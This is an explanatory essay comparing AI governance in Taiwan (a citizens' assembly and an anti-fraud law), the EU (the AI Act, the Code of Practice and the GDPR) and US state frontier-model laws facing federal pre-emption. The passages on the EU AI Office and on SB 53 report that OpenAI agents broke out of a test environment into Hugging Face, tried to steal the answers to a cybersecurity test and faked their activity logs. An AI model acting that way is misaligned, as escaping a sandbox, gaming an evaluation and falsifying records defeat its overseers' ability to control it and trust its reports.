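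Pressian's Korean article *조롱만 하는 SNS?* describes vTaiwan's best-known case, the 2015 dispute between Uber and the taxi industry. Over four weeks, about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes on Polis, the platform Anthropic later used. Uber, taxi groups and three ministries then discussed the points of agreement in a live-streamed meeting. Uber promised to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, and the transport ministry promised to revise its rules.

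Pressian credits Polis with moving the argument from who was right to what both sides could accept, but the agreement did not last. In 2016 a change in the law raised fines on Uber drivers. Uber left Taiwan, its drivers protested against the government, and the company later returned by working with car-rental firms. vTaiwan had no power to bind a ministry or the legislature, so its results had effect only while politicians chose to follow them.

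Tang's team later combined Polis with Join, the government's petition website, where 5,000 signatures oblige a ministry to reply. The ministry does not have to comply, but officials cannot ignore the result.

### How the 2024 assembly worked

The assembly's subject came partly from the public. In 2023 Tang's ministry ran a Polis consultation on AI and held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Tang told British officials and consultants that deepfake fraud and misleading advertisements were among the main harms people had raised (archive.tw, 2024).

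For the next round, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers. It used 111, a number reserved for government messages, so that people could tell the invitation from a scam. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* records 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one per hundred messages. The organisers selected people from this pool to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 of them met online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024.

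Tang described the sampling as at least as rigorous as the best polls. The sample was representative on the characteristics the organisers balanced, but 88% of its 436 people had a college degree or higher. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. Tang argued that holding the event online excluded few of the people who mattered, since online deception affects people who are online, and that it spared older participants the journey. Neither argument addresses the skew in education, which left people with less schooling little voice in the results.

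Participants received a booklet, reviewed by seven scholars, with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. They then split into 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups of people with digital jobs. Software from Stanford University moderated the groups. It allotted speaking time, prompted quieter members to talk and produced a live transcript and summaries, which participants could correct immediately. Tang has stressed that the AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the other nine in their group before an idea went further. Each group also chose two questions for a panel of experts.

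The organisers also had a more ambitious tool, Talk to the City, which uses language models to sort a long transcript into clusters of opinion, but they did not rely on it for the law. According to Tang, the officials who drafted the bill used "old-fashioned reading" of the records from the Stanford platform. AI summaries therefore helped people follow their own discussion but did not determine which of their views reached the drafters.

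### What the participants supported

The assembly was a deliberative poll, like Meta's Community Forums. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion, and the organisers counted any score of 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
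| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

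Support fell for most proposals, though usually from a very high level. According to the ministry, people became more cautious once they saw how complicated the subject was. The large fall on algorithms is the best evidence that the discussion changed minds. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduced an interview with Tang by arguing that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge particular proposals. On algorithms, for example, an ordinary poll would have shown 83% support for a measure that little more than half of the participants still backed after an afternoon's discussion.

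The other figures are harder to interpret. About 85% of participants supported giving platforms primary responsibility, and about 85% supported giving it to the government. Both cannot hold it, so a minister could cite the survey in favour of either. The published proposals were also all for someone to do more, with no option for the government to do less. Participants wanted to know how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech.

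### From the assembly to the fraud law

On 17 April the ministry put the participants' concerns to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI tentatively agreed to let Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre test their models. In May the cabinet approved a bill on fraud and sent it to the legislature (Lo, 2024). Despite months of political turmoil, the legislature passed it in July as the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which came into force on 31 July.

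*Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains what the Act requires of large advertising platforms, initially those of Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Since January 2025, they have had to verify who places and who pays for each advertisement, for example by checking a digital signature or bank account. They must also remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities. A platform that fails to do so can be liable, together with the advertiser, for the losses of people who believed the advertisement. Taipei Times (2024) reported a maximum fine of NT$25 million (about US$780,000) for missing the deadline. For serious violations, the government can slow or block access to the platform.

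Tang told the British visitors that the assembly's "three major suggestions" had gone into the draft. These were broad suggestions to regulate AI harms, to improve platforms' ability to identify deceptive content, and to set up ways of evaluating them. The ministry's report describes a more limited connection between the assembly and the draft, and some of the Act's most important provisions have no counterpart in the published survey.

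| Provision of the Act | Connection with the assembly |
|---|---|
| Advertisements must disclose deepfakes of people | Close to the proposals on labelling AI-generated content, which nearly 90% supported |
| Fines for platforms | 85.5% supported substantial fines for misuse of AI |
| Identity checks for all advertisers | No survey question; a 2023 law already required checks on financial advertisers |
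| Liability for victims' losses | No survey question |

Participants may well have raised identity checks or liability in their groups, but the published results don't show how many would have supported either.

The government had other reasons to act. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study for the independent Taiwan Information Environment Research Center, reports that government and parliamentary priorities shifted fundamentally towards fighting fraud in 2022, two years before the assembly. Meta's conduct was another reason. According to internal documents in a Reuters investigation, carried by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), the company asked for more time to comply with the 2023 rule and then failed to satisfy regulators, who responded by extending the checks to every advertiser.

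The ministry also consulted Meta while writing the new rules, according to Taipei Times (2025). The assembly probably made a strict law easier to defend and may have sped up its passage, but the evidence does not show that Taiwan would have lacked such a law without the assembly.

### The effect on scam advertising

Before the Act, fraudulent advertising was common. Samuel Lin, a police officer quoted by Taipei Times (2024), wrote that investigators had ordered platforms to take down 140,000 fake advertisements between January 2023 and July 2024, more than 90% of them videos on Facebook and YouTube. Meta's staff estimated that 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products.

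The most impressive results come from the government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scam advertisements by 94% over the previous year. However, the ministry had also built an AI system to scan advertisements, opened a website where citizens could report them and partnered with companies, so these figures do not show how much of the decline was due to the Act.

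Meta's internal tests found a much smaller effect. In the few markets that required identity checks for all advertisers, including Taiwan and Singapore, the checks immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Both sets of figures can be right, because Meta measured the immediate effect of one measure on all scams, while the ministry measured the effect of a whole campaign on two kinds of scam. Meta's figure is the better guide to what identity checks achieve alone. Meta is not a neutral source on scams, but it did not expect the public to read these estimates.

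At a press conference that the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026, Meta said it had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. The figure doesn't include the scam advertisements Meta missed, and it could rise either because Meta's detection improved or because criminals submitted more advertisements.

There is little independent evidence. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey* describes a survey by National Taiwan University researchers in which 75% of respondents had received suspicious messages about investments. That suggests scams are still widespread, but many such messages arrive by text or private chat, which rules on advertising don't cover. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, recommends Taiwan's anti-fraud effort as a model for countering Chinese influence operations.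 It puts losses from online scams in 2024 at over $7.4 billion. Researchers can use that figure as a baseline, although the Act was in force for part of that year.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Taiwan has 23 million people and is a small market for Meta, but it forced the company to change how it sold advertising there. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and Meta's staff calculated that the total could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations.

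This is a success for local choice, but it shifted some of the harm to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often to people elsewhere. A company document from March 2025 noted that the revenue had moved to the remaining countries and that the harm would too.

In the earlier example of two regions, stricter rules in one always helped the other. Taiwan's stricter rules made its neighbours worse off, which gave each country a reason to adopt identity checks once others had. Meta's staff concluded that enforcing verification only in some countries would move scams elsewhere instead of stopping them. They estimated that universal checks would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and Meta decided against them. A spokesperson told Reuters that verification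 was "not a silver bullet" and denied that the company had tried to weaken regulation.

A shared minimum standard would suit this problem well. If every country required platforms to verify advertisers, scammers would have fewer places to operate, and each country could still set its own penalties or ban more kinds of advertisement.

### Why politicians used the result

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked on both this assembly and Meta's Community Forums, which differed mainly in who received the results. Meta could decide what to do about its own products, while Taiwan's ministry could propose rules for Meta and ask an elected legislature to enforce them.

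The Ministry of Digital Affairs had not given the assembly a mandate, and its announcement of the results, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote*, promised only that participants' views would be "important references" for policy. But legislators were already asking whether the public trusted the ministry to hold Facebook to account and backed its measures against fraud. The ministry had to answer them and could cite the survey, in which 68.2% of participants expressed trust in the ministry after the discussion, up 9.2 points.

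Tang gave several reasons for the speed of the process. The participants resembled the population, so ministers and legislators had some confidence that the public supported the proposals. Politicians also needed little persuading about deepfakes, because scammers were impersonating them too. And Tang's team had learned from the Uber case to ask about concrete situations, such as whether someone without a professional licence should drive strangers for money, rather than what people thought of the sharing economy. In archive.tw's *Interview with Polly Curtis* (2025), Tang added that a government needs to commit in advance to responding to the public's consensus, because officials find it easy to shift responsibility to others in urgent times.

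By that standard, Taiwan's process depended heavily on political circumstances. The minister believed in deliberation, the legislature wanted action against fraud, and hardly anyone would defend scammers. If any of these had been missing, the assembly's rules would not have obliged the government to respond. The ministry and its research partners also wrote the four discussion questions and the proposals. Participants could reject a proposal but, unlike people in Anthropic's experiment, could not put a new one to a vote of the whole assembly.

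The questions were also too narrow to support the argument for shared rules. Participants discussed how platforms should use AI and respond to its misuse. The proposal closest to AI development was to add information integrity to the evaluation centre's tests of language models. It had 87.9% support, but the companies' agreement to supply models for testing was voluntary.

Taiwan has regulated AI developers much more lightly than advertising platforms. Mok and Chu (2026) report in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* that the AI law Taiwan passed in December 2025 sets no specific penalties and favours new technology where existing laws conflict with it. The law also exempts developers from compensating people for harm from high-risk applications during research and development. Tang and Landemore have since proposed public deliberation on the pace of AI. The companies involved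 have far more to lose on that issue than scam advertising revenue, and Taiwan's legislature has no authority over most of them.

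## The European Union's common rules and national discretion

The European Union has leverage over large AI companies that Taiwan lacks. Its 27 member states form one of the world's largest markets, and its AI Act covers any company that offers an AI model there, wherever the company is based. The EU is also the closest existing thing to a coalition of democracies that sets common rules for AI and leaves some choices to its members.

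Treaty negotiators often weaken obligations to win over reluctant countries, whereas the EU can outvote a reluctant member. Laws proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, need the approval of the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit. In the Council, most laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Outvoted countries must still apply the law, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine them if they don't. European governments built these institutions over decades, which makes the arrangement hard to copy.

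The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Uses such as CV sorting and credit scoring count as high-risk, and companies selling systems for them will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. People using chatbots must be told that they are talking to a machine. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

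### Who enforces the AI Act

| Body | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the Commission | General-purpose models, AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines |
| National regulators | Most other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI used by EU institutions |
| European standards bodies | Technical standards that companies can follow to comply |

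Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and take a model off the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

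The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks and to use its formal powers only if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, wants the Office to be more active. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

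The Act sets out its requirements in general terms, and regulators presume that a company has met them if it follows an official "harmonised" standard. The standards bodies, which get less attention than the regulators, therefore largely decide questions such as how much bias is too much in a hiring system. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that only 9% of the members of the committee writing the AI standards came from civil society. That low share does not prove that the standards will be weak, but it means that few members have the job of representing the people whom the systems judge. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

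### What member states may decide

On many matters, the AI Act limits how strict national rules can be, as well as setting minimum requirements. EU legislators adopted it under their power to harmonise the single market, and its preamble bars states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. For example, a country that thought the requirements for CV-sorting software too weak could not simply add its own tests before companies sold it there.

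States keep more freedom over what their own officials do. The Act does not cover military or national security uses. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions such as searching for a missing person, and each state decides whether to allow those exceptions. States may also give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

The other choices are mostly administrative. Each state picks its regulators and sets many of the penalties, up to European maximums. Germany, for example, made its Federal Network Agency the central authority and left AI in financial services to its financial regulator, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight states had told the Commission which national body would act as the contact point, according to 高, citing a briefing by the Parliament's researchers.

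Much of this discretion belongs to governments and does little for individuals. A member state that allows police facial recognition is using its discretion to give residents less protection from the state. The argument for shared rules relies on the assumption that power is safer when held closer to home. In policing, whether that is true depends a good deal on the country.

### How the Act treats people who modify models

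The rules for general-purpose models depend partly on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

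The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, and the Commission can apply these rules to models below the threshold. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

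Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare it for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

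The exemption is narrow. Anyone must be free to use, alter and redistribute the model without paying, so a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to seek separate permission. Developers may include proportionate safety restrictions. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, however open their licence.

Someone who modifies a model can also become its "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for it. The Commission applies this only to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

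Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. The threshold for modifiers is then 10²⁵ FLOP. A software company adapts the model and sells the result in Europe:

| Compute used for the modification | Share of original | Does the company become the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 0.03% | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 17% | No, if it knows or can estimate the original compute; otherwise yes |
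| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 40% | Yes |

The second row depends on a fallback rule for companies that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with extra duties. In the third row, the law presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and assess the dangers, but it only has to document its own changes.

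The Commission first proposed a much stricter rule. *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, an account of the draft by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have covered even the modification in the first row. Under the final version, nearly everyone is free to fine-tune, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now.

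Compute measures the size of a modification better than its danger. Removing a published model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without exceeding the threshold. The Commission could still decide that such a change had significantly altered the model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Otherwise, the original developer remains responsible. The Commission does not expect that developer to foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the developer should plan for small ones.

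The Act comes fairly close to giving individuals the freedom proposed in the argument for shared rules. A person who alters a published model for private use puts nothing on the market, so the provider's duties don't apply. But the Act doesn't give anyone the right to modify a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

The rules also apply only within the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, the duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there.

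### Drafting the Code of Practice

Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared, and left them fairly vague. The Act therefore provided for a Code of Practice to explain in detail how developers could comply. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means how it meets the same legal duties, and the AI Office may ask it for more information. The Commission can also count adherence in a company's favour when setting a fine.

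Drafting of the code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants, who had answered an open call, included AI developers, other businesses, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They divided into four working groups and commented on successive drafts in meetings and in writing. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the drafts. They published the final text in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

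Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. This followed from the Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process" (quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). Before the drafting began, CCIA, a technology industry association, had asked in *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024) for each group's participation to reflect its role. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) later calculated that nearly half of the participants came from industry and 11% from civil society.

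Campaigners thought technology companies had too much influence. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, had drawn on interviews and lobbying papers to argue that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the final text as a significant step but criticised the closed-door talks with industry.

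Companies mostly complained that the Code asked too much of them. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Google signed the final version but warned that it could slow AI in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged developers to sign because the Code was "[c]o-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Her argument was a sensible way to attract signatures but is unlikely to have reassured the campaigners.

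Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code struck the right balance. The procedure is better evidence. Developers got meetings that others did not, though it is harder to establish how far those meetings changed the text. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the process transparent and inclusive, but also reported complaints that its speed and the technical knowledge required had kept some groups out.

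Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A Commission list has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

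The signatories still have a say in how the Code is interpreted. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, their representatives meet the AI Office in a taskforce, whose fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered how developers should monitor models after release and what they must tell copyright holders about the programs that collect training data. The academics, copyright holders and civil society groups who took part in drafting the Code are not members of the taskforce.

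### Privacy and the problem of a single lead regulator

EU privacy law also combines common rules with national choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives everyone in the EU the same basic rights to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, correct it and, in many cases, have it deleted. AI companies must respect these rights when they train models on personal data or store what users tell a chatbot.

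Some clauses let states vary the rules. Online services that rely on consent to process a child's data need a parent's consent until the child is 16, but a state may lower that age to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium 13. States can also write more specific rules for employees' data, add conditions for health and genetic data, and decide how to reconcile privacy with journalism. These differences have slightly inconvenienced companies but have not undermined anyone's basic rights.

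Enforcement has gone less well. When a company operates across the EU, the data protection authority in the country where it has its main European office takes the lead, so that the company does not have to answer to 27 regulators. Many American technology companies have that office in Ireland. The Irish authority therefore leads most of the important cases against them, on behalf of about 450 million people.

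On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. Meta replied that the advertising was part of its contract with users and needed no separate consent. The Irish authority accepted this argument in its draft decision. Other national authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit overruled the Irish authority, which announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

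The outcome shows that the other members could correct a lenient regulator, but the long wait meant that one country could delay enforcement for all of them. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for such investigations, normally 15 months, which will apply from 2027. The AI Act avoids the same bottleneck for general-purpose models by putting a single European body, the AI Office, in charge of them. This is more centralised, and if the AI Office is timid or short of staff, no national authority can take its place.

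### The delays and simplification of 2026

In 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause to the Act, and the American government opposed the EU's approach. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 |
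| Fines for developers of those models; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

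Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the legislators blamed late standards and slow national authorities for the postponement. They chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready. But a high-risk system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could keep it outside the rules for years by making only minor changes to its design.

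The amendments also narrowed the range of product components that count as high-risk, moved AI in machinery into separate legislation and extended some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). These changes eased the burden on business, but the amendments also moved power from national regulators to Brussels by strengthening the AI Office. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* lists on-site inspections among the office's new powers, along with exclusive authority over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

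Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly buy time. The delay does, however, affect anyone whom an algorithm turns down for a job in 2026. *Participatory AI* (2025), written while the package was still taking shape, described it as a rollback driven by competition with the United States and China.

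### The charge of a democratic deficit

Critics have long accused the EU of a democratic deficit. In a well-known version of this criticism from 2006, Follesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix argued that voters never get a real contest over the EU's leadership or the direction of its policy. Elections to the European Parliament are largely about national politics, and voters cannot remove the Commission as they can remove a government in a general election. Andrew Moravcsik has defended the EU by arguing that elected national governments control its main decisions, that the Parliament provides a second check, and that national democracies also leave technical matters to unelected bodies such as central banks.

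Moravcsik's reply works well for the AI Act itself. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from elected governments then adopted it. No other body examined so far has made rules for AI developers with as much democratic authority. The Omnibus went through the same institutions, and national parliaments received the draft.

But the public would have found it hard to follow the bargaining, because negotiators settle provisional agreements in private. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that committees had approved such an agreement, and the Council had promised to accept it, before the full Parliament voted on 16 June. Lobbyists are better placed to keep up. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on influencing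 EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025.

The charge is stronger against the detailed rules. No legislature voted on the one-third threshold for modifiers, the Code of Practice or the technical standards, yet these determine much of what the Act requires in practice. The elected institutions keep some control, as either the Parliament or the Council can block the Commission from changing the 10²⁵ threshold. But Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the Code's drafting process conflicted with the procedural requirements of EU law, and that its unelected drafters went beyond the Act's requirements in the third draft.

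Ordinary people have little part in any of this between elections. *Participatory AI* points out that legislators did not design the AI Act or the GDPR with participation in mind, and that the public's role under the AI Act is mostly limited to lodging complaints. The Commission did more to involve the public on virtual worlds, a far less important technology than AI, when it brought together about 140 randomly selected citizens in 2023 to make recommendations. A similar panel could have reviewed the drafts of the Code and required the chairs to answer its objections in public, while leaving the drafting to the experts.

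## US state AI laws and federal attempts to override them

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law like the EU's AI Act, so the states have written their own AI laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop them through pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all.

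State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many state laws regulate how AI is used. Texas, for example, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are interacting with AI. California, New York and Illinois go further and regulate the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

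### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. Both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers a very capable model trained with less computation, and California's technology department must advise every year on whether the definitions in the state's law are still appropriate.

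The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and a summary of the final New York law by the law firm Davis Polk (2026) show how similar the two are for large developers:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Same |
| New models | Publish a report with risk assessments | Same |
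| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision |
| Regulator's power to make rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

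Under both laws, the developer writes its own framework, deciding which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what it would do about them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as a way of producing evidence for later policy, since legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may act too late if they wait.

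The public will see only part of that evidence, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish an anonymised annual summary instead. The law also pre-empts local governments, much as federal proposals would pre-empt the states, by barring cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The attack that nobody had to report

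The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local (2026). A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The threshold is high. An incident meets it if the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, causes death or injury. It also qualifies if a "catastrophic risk" materialises, which means more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or damage exceeds $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring qualifies only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which seems close to this last category, but California did not apply it. New York uses the same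 criteria, so if it interpreted them as California did, its faster deadline would have made no difference.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack, though this can't be tested now. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations in November for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and a way to respond to emergencies. If the legislature acts on them, SB 53 will have been useful despite its weakness, because it exposed a gap within its first year.

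### Federal pressure without a federal law

The first serious attempt at pre-emption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans attached to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. An attempt to pre-empt state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

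On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argued at the time. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department's list and steps by two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

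Two states nevertheless retreated. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a narrower law based on notices before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

The White House put more direct pressure on Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a law much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then helped to kill the bill in a friendly state Senate by telling the majority leader that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia still went on to unseat a state senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

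### Federal floors and federal ceilings

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The phrase does not make clear whether the standard would be a floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which would not.

If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and that rule were a floor, it would override California's 15-day limit, but another state could still require reports within 24 hours. If the rule were a ceiling, no state could require faster reporting.

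| Proposal | State laws it would override | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws generally, for ten years | Ceiling with no federal rules beneath it |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Ceiling |
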